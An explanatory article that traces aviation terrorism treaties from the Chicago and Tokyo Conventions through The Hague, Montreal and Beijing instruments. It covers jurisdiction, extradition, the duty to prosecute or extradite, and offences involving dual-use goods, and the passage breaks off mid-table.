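# Aviation terrorism treaties and controls on explosives and other dual-use inputs after attacks

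## How aviation law dealt with crime on aircraft before 1970

Aviation terrorism treaties are agreements in which governments commit to a common way of dealing with people who hijack, bomb or otherwise attack civil aircraft. States signed the first of them in 1963. There are also more technical controls, such as additives in plastic explosive, limits on fertiliser sales, and searches of passengers and their bags. Plastic explosive and fertiliser are dual-use inputs, which have wide lawful uses but can also be used in an attack. The question of how to control such inputs now also arises for the computer chips and model files behind artificial intelligence.

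Rules against such attacks can work in four ways. They can ensure that some court will try anyone who seizes or blows up an aircraft. They can put pressure on a state that shelters the offender, for instance by cutting its air links. They can regulate the material used, or they can require checkpoint staff to look for weapons and bombs before take-off. A detection marker is an additive that makes an explosive easier to find before it goes off. An identification taggant is a coded additive that lets investigators learn who made an explosive and roughly when.

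Before 1970, international law on crime aboard aircraft dealt almost entirely with the offender, but it did not require anyone to punish hijackers.

### ICAO and the Chicago Convention

The legal framework for international flying dates from 7 December 1944, when governments meeting in Chicago signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention. Two of its rules bear on crime on aircraft: every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and every aircraft has the nationality of the one state that registers it. An airliner therefore keeps its legal tie to that state when it flies through another country's airspace or over the high seas.

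The same treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency in Montreal where states negotiate aviation treaties and standards. According to ICAO, 52 states signed the treaty at Chicago, and the organisation came into being on 4 April 1947 and joined the UN system that October. Each member state, of which there are now 193, has one vote in the Assembly. A Council of 36 members (21 under the 1944 text) handles the continuing work, including adopting technical standards that states must follow unless they notify ICAO that their own rules differ.

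The Chicago Convention contains little about crime. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on early hijackings, part of its published diplomatic history, credits the treaty with prohibiting the seizure of aircraft, but no article does so. The closest is Article 4, in which each state promises not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the treaty's aims, but that promise binds only states. Article 12 includes a duty to prosecute people who break the rules on the flight and manoeuvre of aircraft. This duty covered a pilot who ignored the traffic rules, but it did not require states to prosecute a passenger for putting a gun to the pilot's head.

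### From draft to binding treaty

Treaties are slow to become binding, which matters for the dates that follow. ICAO's procedure, restated in *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Items 42 and 43* (2022), begins in its Legal Committee, which sends a draft to the Council once the committee considers it final. The Council may circulate the draft to governments, and if it does, it must give them at least four months to comment. A diplomatic conference considers the draft no sooner than six months after the Council has sent it out. If the delegates approve the text, they adopt it and open it for signature.

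Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to it. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the official keeper of several treaties, a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification shows that it is willing to continue the process and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, and the interval gives it time to get approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can often join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

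Each state lodges its document of ratification or accession with a depositary. The treaty enters into force once the required number of documents has been lodged, but only for states that have ratified or acceded. The Chicago Convention required 26 documents and a further thirty days, and entered into force two years and four months after it was signed.

### One hijacked flight and the states that might try the hijacker

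An airliner registered in state A might be over the high seas when a passenger, a citizen of state C, draws a pistol and forces the pilot to land in state B. Which states could then put him on trial?

In *Three International Conventions on Hijacking and Offences on Board Aircraft*, a manual for Commonwealth governments, Lloyd Jones (1982) distinguishes three powers that lawyers group together as criminal jurisdiction: the power to make rules, the power to enforce them through executive action such as arrest, and the power of courts to try people under them. A state can exercise the enforcement power only within its own territory, so once a hijacked aircraft is on the ground, only the police of the country where it landed can arrest the hijacker, even if another country objects.

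The power to make rules reaches further. A can claim the case because many legal systems treat a registered aircraft rather like national territory, and C can claim it because the offender is its citizen. The passengers' home countries may claim it on behalf of the victims. B also has an argument, since the hijacker was still in control when the aircraft entered its airspace. International law left states largely free to make such claims or not.

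That freedom left gaps. In *R v Martin*, an English case of 1956, prosecutors charged several people with possessing raw opium on a British aircraft between Bahrain and Singapore. The judge, Devlin, held that the drug regulations applied only to acts in England, so the possession was not an offence. A 1949 statute let English courts try offences committed on British aircraft elsewhere, but in his view it only provided a place to try acts that were already crimes.

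Tswanya's law thesis, *Analysis of the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives* (1991), recounts *United States v Cordova*, in which two passengers fought in the rear of an aircraft over the high seas. So many others crowded round to watch that the pilot had trouble keeping the aircraft balanced. The United States could not punish the two men because it had no law covering such a fight there.

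The law of piracy lets any state try a pirate, but it fits hijacking badly. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas defines piracy as acts committed for private ends, on the high seas or elsewhere outside any state's jurisdiction, and (on the usual reading) by people on one ship or aircraft against another. A hijacker over the high seas meets the location requirement, but he attacks the aircraft he is on. If his motive is political, he also fails the "private ends" test, and Lloyd Jones observes that most hijackers had openly political aims.

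Suppose A's law does cover the seizure and A wants the man back. It must ask B for extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another. B usually has no duty to agree unless the two states have an extradition treaty. Even a treaty may not help, because some cover only crimes committed in the requesting state's territory, and the seizure happened over the sea.

The political offence exception is a further obstacle, because it allows a state to refuse to extradite someone whose crime it regards as political. The UN Secretariat surveyed extradition instruments in *Measures to Prevent International Terrorism Which Endangers or Takes Innocent Human Lives* (1972) and found the exception in most of them, generally without a definition of "political". Some instruments expressly left the decision to the state receiving the request, in this case B.

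Governments had been narrowing the political offence exception to extradition for more than a century. Belgian courts had disagreed over whether the law allowed the extradition of French suspects accused of trying to blow up a train carrying Napoleon III. The Belgian parliament then legislated that murdering a foreign head of state or a member of his family was not a political crime, and many later treaties copied the clause. Others excluded anarchist attacks, especially cruel acts, or offences that were more criminal than political. None of these exclusions clearly covers a man who hijacks an airliner to escape a dictatorship and hurts nobody, and the country asked to extradite him might well consider him a refugee.

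### The Tokyo Convention of 1963

ICAO's lawyers began studying crime on aircraft in 1950, according to the US State Department, and had a draft treaty by 1959. Lloyd Jones quotes the British judge Richard Wilberforce, who in 1963 was worried about long flights on which passengers were "plentifully supplied with alcoholic stimulants", and about smugglers of gold, drugs and diamonds. Hijacking was not the lawyers' main concern. The treaty was signed in Tokyo on 14 September 1963 as the *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft*, or Tokyo Convention. It covers crimes on board and acts that endanger safety or good order, whether or not those acts are crimes.

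The Tokyo Convention's most detailed part concerns the aircraft commander, or captain. Broadly, on a flight with some foreign element, the commander has special powers from when the external doors close after boarding until one opens for people to leave.

- The commander may restrain anyone he reasonably believes has committed, or is about to commit, such an act. He can order the crew to help but can only ask passengers. Restraint normally ends on landing, unless he means to hand the person over.
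- He may put such a person off the aircraft in any country where it lands, so far as safety or good order requires it.
- He may deliver a person to the authorities of a state party if he believes that person has committed a serious offence under the law of the state of registration. The treaty has no definition of "serious", so the judgement is his.

Neither the aircraft commander nor anyone who helps him is liable for actions taken in accordance with the treaty. Lloyd Jones reads this to mean that the protection lapses if there were no reasonable grounds for the action. The commander's powers are useful against a drunk passenger, but they offer little once a hijacker has taken the cockpit, because they presuppose that the commander is still in control.

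Article 3 is the treaty's main answer to cases like *Martin* and *Cordova*. It makes the state of registration competent to try offences on board and requires that state to take the measures needed to establish its jurisdiction. In the example, A must now extend its law to offences on its aircraft outside its borders. Other states keep any jurisdiction their own laws give them, although under Article 4 they may interfere with a foreign aircraft in flight only on listed grounds, such as an offence by or against one of their own citizens. The treaty sets no order of priority if several states want to try the case.

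Lloyd Jones thought the important gain was that at least one state would always have jurisdiction. He also saw a weakness in tying jurisdiction to registration. When an airline charters an aircraft from another country and flies it with its own crew, the only state obliged to extend its law to the aircraft may have very little to do with the flight. A 2014 protocol addressed this by replacing Article 3 with a text that also gives jurisdiction to the state of landing and the state of the operator.

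Article 11 is the main article devoted to hijacking. The drafters added it after American and Venezuelan proposals at a committee session in Rome in 1962. If someone on board unlawfully uses force or threats to seize or interfere with an aircraft in flight, or is about to, states parties must take "all appropriate measures" to restore or preserve the lawful commander's control. The state where the aircraft lands must let passengers and crew continue their journey as soon as practicable and return the aircraft and cargo to those entitled to them.

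### What state B could still do with the hijacker

In the example of the airliner on B's runway, if A and B are both parties, B must release the passengers, crew and aircraft. It must immediately make a preliminary inquiry into the facts. It must take the hijacker into custody if it is "satisfied that the circumstances so warrant", but may hold him only for as long as is reasonably needed to start criminal or extradition proceedings. If B detains him, it must tell A and C. It must also report the inquiry's findings and say whether it intends to exercise jurisdiction.

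B may answer that it does not, and nothing in the treaty obliges it to prosecute. Article 16 removes one technical obstacle to extradition by requiring states to treat the offence as if it had also taken place in A's territory, but under the same article nothing in the treaty creates an obligation to extradite. If B wants neither to try the man nor to surrender him, Article 15 entitles him, if he wishes to travel on, to go to any destination he chooses as soon as practicable. B could also let him stay. A must have jurisdiction but need not use it, and it does not have to make hijacking a crime.

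The UN Secretariat concluded in 1972 that the Tokyo Convention's articles on hijacking were not "in any way" concerned with suppressing it. Tswanya similarly argues that the treaty deals only with the aftermath of a hijacking, disagreeing with the earlier commentators Boyle and Pulsifer, who had listed hijacking among its major subjects. The treaty's wording supports him, except that Article 11 also applies when a seizure is about to happen.

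Tswanya blames Article 2 more, calling it an Achilles heel. It excludes offences against penal laws "of a political nature" from the treaty, except where the safety of the aircraft, or of people or property on board, requires otherwise. He reports that hijackers claiming asylum, and governments sympathetic to them, often relied on this exclusion. But the safety exception seems to cover nearly anyone who takes over an aircraft by force. Tswanya cites a ruling of Turkey's Supreme Court on two Soviet citizens who hijacked an Aeroflot aircraft to Turkey in October 1970, killing a stewardess. The court held that they were extraditable and that their political motive was no defence. Article 16 is surely the larger weakness. Even without Article 2, B could have refused A's request, either under the political offence exception in their extradition treaty or because they had no such treaty.

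A stronger model existed in the League of Nations' 1937 convention on terrorism, which obliged states either to extradite terrorists or to try them. The League had sponsored it after the assassination of King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille in 1934. The convention never came into force, which may help explain why nobody put a similar duty into a treaty about order on board aircraft.

Even the modest Tokyo Convention took more than six years after signing to enter into force. It needed twelve ratifications, followed by a ninety-day wait. The US State Department lists 29 signatories, but a 1968 congressional report that it draws on found that only seven states had ratified: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Philippines, Portugal, the Republic of China and Italy. Britain, which is not on that list, ratified on 29 November 1968. The twelfth ratification came in September 1969, and the treaty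 entered into force on 4 December. By then, ICAO's lawyers were already drafting another treaty in response to a wave of hijackings. The Tokyo Convention eventually became one of the most widely accepted treaties in aviation, with 185 parties by September 2014.

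## The 1970 Hague Convention and the duty to prosecute or extradite hijackers

Hijacking was still uncommon when states signed the Tokyo Convention. The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a legal commentary on the treaty of the same name, counts 67 hijackings between 1930 and 1967, then 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. The French Senate's figures are slightly lower for 1968 and 1969 (32 and nearly 80) but reach more than 100 for 1970, so it is unclear which year was the peak. Evans's *Aircraft Hijacking* counts 277 hijacked aircraft from 1969 to 1972. Adding the 1968 hijackings gives a little over 300 for the whole wave.

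Such totals depend partly on how the compiler counts failed attempts. Volpe and Stewart (1970), in *Aircraft Hijacking*, list 51 successful hijackings of US aircraft in 1968 and 1969 and 11 failed attempts. Volpe was the US Secretary of Transportation, and Stewart was a government lawyer in the American delegation at The Hague.

Most hijackers of US aircraft wanted to go to Cuba, with which Washington had no diplomatic relations. Others used the passengers to bargain. In July 1968 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) seized an El Al airliner, and Israel released 16 Arab prisoners to get the aircraft and passengers back, according to The Spectator's *The radical networks that hijacked the 1970s*. In August 1969 hijackers took a TWA airliner to Damascus. Syria let most of the passengers and crew travel on but detained six Israelis, the US State Department recorded. Some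 hijackers wanted money. The US State Department's *U.S. Response to Hijackings* mentions two Americans who took a Western Airlines aircraft and $500,000 in ransom to Algeria, a case that officials were still trying to resolve in 1972.

### Negotiating the treaty

In Buenos Aires in September 1968, ICAO's Assembly urged states to join the Tokyo Convention, invited them to apply Article 11 (on returning the aircraft and letting passengers continue) even before they ratified, and asked the Council to study other measures against hijacking. Few delegates thought Article 11 was enough, and Tswanya quotes one from New Zealand who called it "just a piece of paper".

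The Council referred the legal questions to the Legal Committee, and a subcommittee of thirteen states first met in February 1969. The United States wanted hijackers to have no safe haven, so it proposed requiring every party to extradite a hijacker to the state where the aircraft was registered, unless he was a citizen of the country holding him. No other member supported this, according to a State Department letter that Volpe and Stewart reproduce.

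Narrower American proposals also won little support. Only Colombia agreed that hijacking should not count as a political offence in extradition cases, and only Colombia and Nigeria would accept the new treaty as an independent basis for extradition. The other ten members, who included Algeria, Britain, Canada, France and Israel, backed neither idea. Most of the subcommittee wanted to make hijacking punishable and leave the rest to normal extradition and prosecution practice. Under its draft, states were to punish or extradite hijackers but kept their traditional discretion over both. The Legal Committee kept the substance and approved the text as a final draft in March 1970 by 17 votes to none (ICAO, 1970).

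By 1970, hijacking was no longer mainly an American problem. From January 1969 to June 1970, ICAO counted 118 seizures of aircraft and 14 acts of sabotage or armed attack, which killed 96 people and involved the airlines of 47 countries. After bombs exploded on two European airliners in early 1970, eleven European governments called an extraordinary session of the ICAO Assembly. The Assembly met that June and urged states to reach agreement at a diplomatic conference in December.

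In early September 1970, members of the PFLP seized four airliners. They took three to the Jordanian desert and flew the fourth to Cairo via Beirut, where they let the passengers off in Cairo and destroyed the aircraft. They held the remaining passengers to obtain the release of PFLP members imprisoned in other countries. At the group's request, Egypt passed on a list of names. All the hostages eventually went free.

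President Nixon responded on 11 September by calling on all governments to accept the treaty and to suspend flights to any country that refused to punish or extradite hijackers involved in "international blackmail". A week later the United States asked a special session of the ICAO Council to endorse such suspensions. The Council agreed only that states should consult on request about joint action, "without excluding" a suspension of air services. It also asked the Legal Committee to consider a separate treaty on the subject, so the Hague conference could proceed without deciding on sanctions.

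Extradition remained contentious. United Nations records show that when a UN committee debated a resolution on hijacking that autumn, Lebanon proposed tying its wording on extradition to the rules the conference would draw up. At The Hague, the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies argued for compulsory extradition, much as the United States had in 1969, but the idea was again rejected. The conference also rejected an American proposal to give the aircraft's state of registration priority when several countries requested the same hijacker. But it strengthened the draft by requiring every party to be able to try a hijacker found on its territory, wherever the crime took place.

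A conference of 77 states adopted the *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, or Hague Convention, on 16 December 1970. No state voted against it, Algeria and Chile abstained, and 50 states signed. It was to enter into force thirty days after ratification by ten signatories that had taken part in the conference. Japan ratified first, in April 1971, and Switzerland and the United States completed the required number on 14 September. The treaty entered into force on 14 October 1971, ten months after signing, whereas the Tokyo Convention had taken more than six years. The human rights group Equipo Nizkor reprints the text and the ratification dates in *Convention for the suppression of unlawful seizure of aircraft* (1970).

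### The treaty applied to one hijacking

In the earlier example, a citizen of state C forces an airliner registered in state A to land in state B. Suppose all three states are parties to the Hague Convention. The hijacker says he was fleeing a dictatorship, A wants him extradited, and B sympathises with him.

Article 1 of the Convention makes it an offence for anyone on board an aircraft in flight to unlawfully seize or take control of it by force, threats or other intimidation. Attempting to do so, or acting as an accomplice on board, is also an offence. The definition applies whatever the person's motive.

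However, the definition leaves out several cases. An aircraft counts as in flight only while its external doors are closed, so someone the crew overpowers during boarding has committed a crime only under local law. The article also does not cover a crew that takes a bribe to change course, someone on the ground who threatens by radio to set off a bomb, or an accomplice who hides a pistol on board and gets off before departure. Delegates at The Hague rejected an attempt to include helpers on the ground. The Commonwealth's commentary calls this regrettable but notes that the law of the country where the helper acted would probably apply.

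**Penalties (Article 2).** Each state party must make hijacking punishable by "severe penalties", but the treaty sets no minimum. Tswanya explains this as a compromise, because criminal laws varied widely and some countries had no penalty for hijacking. American law already provided for death in some circumstances and otherwise at least twenty years in prison. Another state could choose a much shorter sentence and still argue that it had complied.

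Article 3 of the convention excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service. The convention generally applies if the aircraft took off or actually landed outside its state of registration, even if the flight was meant to be domestic. For example, if an aircraft registered in state A is flying between two cities in A, the convention applies once a hijacker diverts it to state B. If the hijacker instead forced an international flight from A to land inside A, most of the convention would not apply, since A could deal with him itself. But the duties on custody, prosecution and extradition would still apply if he were later found in another country.

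Under Article 4, the country that registered the aircraft must be able to try the hijacker, and so must the country where the aircraft lands with him still on board. If an airline has leased the aircraft without a crew, the country where that airline has its main place of business must also have jurisdiction. This last rule partly closes the gap that the Tokyo Convention left for chartered aircraft.

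Article 4(2) covers a hijacker who flees to a state that has no connection with the flight. That state must be able to try him if it does not extradite him to one of the states listed in Article 4(1). The attempted bombing of an Iberia aircraft, which Tswanya recounts, shows what could happen without such a rule. A Spaniard named Abarca left a suitcase of explosives among the luggage at Geneva airport and fled to Belgium. Belgium refused to extradite him to Switzerland because it considered the offence political, and could not try him because he was a foreigner who had acted abroad.

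A country where a hijacker is found cannot know in advance whether an extradition will succeed, so in practice it needs a law that covers hijackings anywhere. Britain's Hijacking Act 1971 applies whatever the hijacker's nationality, wherever the aircraft is registered, and whether or not the aircraft is in the United Kingdom. The duty to prosecute or extradite also covers hijackings in which no other country involved has joined the treaty.

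Under Article 6, a state where a hijacker is found has much the same duties of custody, inquiry and notification as under the Tokyo Convention. It still need not detain him unless it is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it. The Commonwealth's commentary describes that condition as hard to explain, since Article 7 seems to require some measure to secure his presence in every case.

Under Article 7, a state that does not extradite a hijacker found in its territory must submit the case to its competent authorities for prosecution, "without exception whatsoever". Those authorities must decide as they would for any other serious crime under that state's law. They may not drop the case simply because the government likes the hijacker's cause, if they would have pursued an ordinary kidnapper on the same evidence. Lawyers often call this duty to prosecute or extradite by its Latin name, *aut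 dedere aut judicare*.

Article 8 of the Hague Convention adds hijacking to the extraditable crimes in every existing extradition treaty between its parties, and they promise to include it in future ones. If a country's law requires a treaty for extradition and it has none with the country requesting the suspect, it may use the Convention instead, but it does not have to. The other conditions in its law still apply. As under the Tokyo Convention, the parties treat the crime for extradition purposes as if it had also happened in the requesting country.

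Article 8 of the Hague Convention preserves the conditions that the requested state's law places on extradition, which may include the political offence exception. Tswanya argues that the Convention discarded this exception, but the Commonwealth's commentary says, more convincingly, that the treaty does not deal with it. Nothing in Article 8 prevents the requested state from calling a hijacking political and refusing to extradite the suspect. If it refuses, it must send the case to its own prosecutors.

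Courts could disagree about whether the same hijacking was a political offence. After the 1970 Aeroflot hijacking to Turkey, a lower court found the offence political and the two men entitled to asylum, but a higher court ruled that they could be extradited. Green, in *Piracy of Aircraft and the Law*, suspected a diplomatic bargain, because the Soviet authorities were then holding an American officer based in Turkey. Even after the second ruling, the final decision on extradition rested with the Turkish government.

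### What the duty requires

Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, wrote that a state should either punish a fugitive or hand him over. Treaties now use "prosecute" instead of "punish" because the accused may be innocent. The UN International Law Commission's *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014) traces the variants of this duty. Under the 1929 treaty on counterfeiting and others modelled on it, a state generally has to prosecute only after it has refused to extradite. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to search for people suspected of grave war crimes and bring them before their own courts, though they may hand suspects to another state instead.

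The Hague Convention adapted the 1949 approach. About three-quarters of the treaties since 1970 with a duty to prosecute or extradite follow its wording, including treaties on hostage-taking, torture and corruption.

The fullest judicial account of how the duty works is *Belgium v Senegal* (2012), a case under the torture treaty. The International Court of Justice held that extradition is an option but prosecution is an obligation, whether or not anyone has asked for the suspect. The state must begin an inquiry as soon as it has reason to suspect a person on its territory, and at the latest when someone files a complaint against him. The inquiry must go beyond asking his name and telling him the charges. The ruling binds only Belgium and Senegal, but the International Law Commission considers it a guide to the Hague Convention because the two treaties use the same formula. On that reading,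 B cannot simply wait for A's request, or ignore the hijacker because A has lost interest.

### How a hijacker could still avoid punishment

B's prosecutors may examine the case and decide not to charge the suspect, perhaps because the evidence is weak or because he is a child or legally insane. In some legal systems the authorities can also discontinue a case at their discretion. If they do charge him, a court may acquit him or give him a light sentence. The French text refers to submitting the case *pour l'exercice de l'action pénale* (for the bringing of criminal proceedings). Tswanya thinks this wording could cause misunderstanding but still concludes that the duty is only to present the case.

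The subcommittee's majority had wanted to leave prosecution to normal national practice, and according to the Commonwealth's commentary, it is unreasonable to expect states to give up all discretion. A duty to convict would also make the trial pointless. The main difficulty is that a state's prosecutors may not be independent of its government, and outsiders would struggle to prove that those prosecutors had treated a hijacker more leniently than other criminals.

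The Hague Convention allows a state to let a hijacker stay, but the state must then submit his case to its prosecutors. The American delegate who signed the treaty said that it "deprives hijackers of asylum from prosecution". In January 1971 two Kashmiris hijacked an Indian airliner to Lahore and demanded the release of political prisoners in India. Pakistan immediately gave them asylum. If the convention had bound Pakistan, the government could still have refused to return them, but it would have had to submit their case to its prosecutors. Tswanya reports that states later tended to sentence hijackers first and consider asylum after they had served their time.

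The convention left room for asylum because too many governments wanted to keep the right to grant it. According to the Commonwealth's commentary, a treaty with compulsory extradition would have been unlikely to win general support because hijackers so often had political motives. The votes in the 1969 subcommittee support this view. By the time the commentary appeared, 100 states had joined the compromise treaty. Green points out that international law generally did not oblige countries to grant asylum to hijackers, and some chose not to. In March 1971, for example, Canada deported a young American who had hijacked an aircraft on his way to an army induction ceremony. Immigration officers handed him to US authorities at the border without extradition proceedings.

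The Hague Convention sets no automatic penalty for a member state that ignores it. A state holding a hijacker must report to the ICAO Council on what it did with him, but the treaty gives the Council no power to punish it. Another member state can seek arbitration and, if the two cannot agree on how to organise it within six months, take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. A state can block that route by opting out of the disputes clause when it joins, and it can leave the treaty on six months' notice. States that had not joined, such as Cuba at the time, owed nothing under it.

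The Hague drafters did not have to settle the question of sanctions because the ICAO Council had already assigned it to separate negotiations. In its September resolution, the Council asked the lawyers to consider amending bilateral air transport agreements "to remove all doubt" about the authority to suspend flights, which suggests that some governments hesitated because they feared a suspension would breach those agreements.

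In *Possible Actions Against Countries Which are Uncooperative on Hijacking*, Irwin listed for Nixon the countries that had been or might be uncooperative when hijacked aircraft landed there, and the sanctions available against them. In 1972, with the Hague Convention in force, the United States was still asking ICAO to resume work on a sanctions treaty.

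## Later treaties on sabotage, airport attacks and aircraft used as weapons

The Hague Convention deals only with people who seize an aircraft while they are on board. A bomber who checks in a suitcase and never boards commits no offence under it. On 21 February 1970, a bomb killed all 47 people on a Swissair flight from Zurich to Tel Aviv. Another bomb exploded that day on an Austrian Airlines flight from Frankfurt, damaging the aircraft, but it landed.

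ICAO's lawyers kept the Hague model, including its duty to prosecute or extradite, but changed the list of crimes to cover such attacks. Governments extended the list in 1971, 1988 and 2010, each time in response to attacks.

### Bombs and sabotage: the 1971 Montreal Convention

On 23 September 1971 a conference in Montreal adopted the *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Civil Aviation*, or Montreal Convention. Article 1 makes it an offence to do any of the following unlawfully and intentionally:

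- commit violence against a person on board an aircraft in flight, if this is likely to endanger the aircraft;
- destroy an aircraft in service, or damage it so that it cannot fly or is likely to be unsafe in flight;
- place on an aircraft in service, or cause someone else to place there, a device or substance likely to do such damage;
- destroy, damage or interfere with air navigation facilities, if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight;
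- pass on information known to be false, and so endanger an aircraft in flight.

Attempts also count. So does helping as an accomplice, who no longer has to be on board.

An aircraft is "in service" from when ground staff or crew begin preparing it for a particular flight until 24 hours after any landing. If an airliner lands at 10 p.m. on Monday and is due to leave on Wednesday morning, a cleaner who hides a bomb under a seat at noon on Tuesday commits the offence as soon as he puts it there, even though the cabin is empty. A passenger who checks in a suitcase containing a bomb has "caused" the baggage handlers to place it on board.

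If the cleaner waits until midnight on Tuesday, the 24 hours will have run out. Placing the bomb then falls outside the third offence if preparation for the next flight has not begun. The time limit leaves only a narrow gap, however, because he has destroyed an aircraft in service if the bomb explodes after take-off, and prosecutors can charge him with attempting to do so if someone finds it first.

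The Montreal Convention also requires the country where the crime took place to have jurisdiction, which matters because a saboteur may never travel on the aircraft. If the convention had bound Switzerland and Belgium, Belgium would have had to extradite Abarca, the man behind the Geneva suitcase bomb, or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

Lloyd Jones wrote that the Hague and Montreal treaties "come close" to letting any state try these crimes. ICAO's *Draft Report on the Work of the Legal Committee* (2009), which marks later proposals against the older wording, shows that the Montreal treaty required a state with no link to the crime to be able to try a suspect found on its territory only for the first three of its five offences. Someone who sabotaged a radio beacon and fled to an uninvolved country might therefore find that its courts had no power to try him.

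The convention entered into force on 26 January 1973 and has 190 parties, according to ICAO's list of parties, *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*. Libya later relied on it in its dispute with Britain and the United States over the Lockerbie bombing.

### Attacks in the terminal: the 1988 protocol

On 27 December 1985 gunmen with rifles and grenades attacked passengers near the check-in counters of the Rome and Vienna airports, killing more than a dozen people. Italy and Austria could try the attackers for murder under their own laws. But the victims were not on board an aircraft, and the gunmen had not destroyed one, so the Montreal Convention did not require other countries to prosecute or extradite an attacker who escaped.

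States filled this gap with a protocol to the Montreal Convention, signed on 24 February 1988. It applies to airports serving international civil aviation and covers three kinds of act:

- violence against a person that causes, or is likely to cause, death or serious injury;
- destroying or seriously damaging the airport's facilities, or an aircraft there that is not in service;
- disrupting the airport's services.

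The offender must act unlawfully and intentionally, using a "device, substance or weapon". The act must endanger, or be likely to endanger, safety at that airport.

This last condition keeps many ordinary crimes out of the treaty. If a man stabs his business partner in an airport car park, he has used a weapon and caused a serious injury, but a court might well find that he endangered nobody else. Gunmen who fire into a check-in queue clearly meet the condition. Staff who close an airport by going on strike fall outside the treaty because they use no device or weapon.

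Under the protocol, a country where an airport attacker is found must be able to try him if it does not extradite him to the country where the attack took place. The protocol does not cover airports with only domestic flights, create an offence of threatening an attack, or mention people who organise attacks from elsewhere. It entered into force on 6 August 1989, according to the entry *Protocol for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts of Violence* in the LegaCarta treaty database, and more than 170 states have joined.

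### September 11 and the Beijing treaties

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people. ICAO Council president Onuma and secretary general Salazar (2026) recall in *Honouring the victims of 9/11* that representatives of 169 countries met at ICAO within two weeks and unanimously condemned the use of aircraft as weapons. The law journal article *Will the new ICAO-Beijing instruments build a Chinese wall* reports that the Assembly also told the Council to review whether the existing treaties could deal with new threats.

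The older treaties already covered much of what the hijackers did. Seizing the aircraft by force was an offence under the Hague Convention, and destroying aircraft in service was an offence under the Montreal Convention. But all four flights were domestic flights on American aircraft, so both treaties mattered mainly if a suspect was found in another country. Because the hijackers were dead, any suspect abroad would be someone who had planned, paid for or assisted the attacks. The Hague Convention covered accomplices only if they were on board. The Montreal Convention had no such limit, but each country's law would decide whether the person who gave the orders counted as an accomplice.

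The review took nine years. According to *The Beijing Convention of 2010*, more than eighty states attended the conference in Beijing from 30 August to 10 September 2010. The conference produced two treaties. The Beijing Convention replaces the Montreal Convention and its airports protocol between states that join it, and the Beijing Protocol amends the Hague Convention.

The *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation* (2010), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, makes it an offence to use an aircraft in service "for the purpose of causing death", serious injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. The offence does not require a hijacking, so it covers someone who legally hires an aircraft and flies it into an office block. An earlier draft covered any use "in a manner that causes or is likely to cause" such harm. The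 final wording requires a purpose, so it excludes a pilot who kills people through recklessness.

Two more offences cover biological, chemical and nuclear (BCN) weapons and explosive, radioactive or "similar" substances. The first is releasing them from an aircraft, and the second is using them on board or against an aircraft, in either case in a way that causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or serious damage. Spraying nerve agent over a town from a crop-dusting aircraft would fall under the first offence.

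**Cyberattacks.** The Beijing Convention keeps the 1971 offence of interfering with air navigation facilities but defines those facilities to include "signals, data, information or systems necessary for the navigation of the aircraft". A person who feeds false position signals to airliners commits this offence if doing so is likely to endanger them in flight and the facilities serve international navigation. The offence does not cover locking an airline's booking system for ransom, because aircraft can navigate without it. An attack on an airport's computers might come under the separate airport offence, but only if it endangers safety at the airport and a court accepts that the attacker used a "device".

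The Beijing Protocol similarly extends the crime of hijacking to include seizing or controlling an aircraft "by any technological means", even if the offender is not on board. The aircraft must be in service, but its doors need not be closed. These changes cover people whom the 1970 text did not, such as a hijacker overpowered by the crew during boarding or someone who takes control by radio from the ground.

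ICAO's Assembly now urges states to ratify both texts "as a means for dealing with cyberattacks", according to ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026). ICAO's list of documents for its Legal Committee's October 2026 session includes a South African paper on cyber vulnerabilities outside current air law. The committee found potential gaps in the treaties' coverage of cyber threats and other offences and called for further legal work, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). It also wanted more work on how existing treaties apply to aircraft without a pilot on board. Onuma and Salazar put terrorist use of such aircraft first among the new threats.

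**Organisers and helpers.** The Beijing Convention makes it an offence to organise or direct any of the attacks, or to make a credible threat of most of them. Each party must also criminalise agreeing with others to commit an offence, contributing to a group's offence, or both. A contributor must either share the group's criminal aim or know that it intends to commit the offence. Agreement and contribution can each be punishable even if nobody carries out the attack.

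Deliberately helping an offender to escape justice is also a crime. The 2009 draft would have made it an offence to fly fugitives wanted under any of nine terrorism treaties. The final text covers only help for people who have committed the convention's own offences, and states may keep legal exemptions for an offender's relatives. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands are among those that have said they will.

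The rules on companies are weaker. A state may, but does not have to, make a company liable when one of its managers commits an offence in that role. A state that does so must try to make the criminal, civil or administrative penalties effective.

**Political offences.** Both Beijing texts bar a state from refusing extradition solely because it considers the crime political, as ICAO's *Detailed Information for States on Ratification of Six Key Treaties* (2022) explains. Under the Beijing Protocol, state B in the earlier example could no longer refuse to extradite the hijacker for that reason. It could still refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that the other government wanted to punish him for his political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

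### Carrying dangerous and dual-use goods by air

The most contentious part of the Beijing Convention makes it an offence to transport certain items on board an aircraft, to cause their transport or to "facilitate" it. Most of the wording comes from a 2005 treaty on crimes at sea. The state of mind that prosecutors must prove depends on the item.

| Item carried | What the person must have known or intended | Can the non-proliferation exemption apply? |
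|---|---|---|
| Explosive or radioactive material | Knew that someone intended to use it, or threaten to use it, to cause death, serious injury or damage, in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organisation | No |
| A BCN weapon | Knew that it was a BCN weapon | No |
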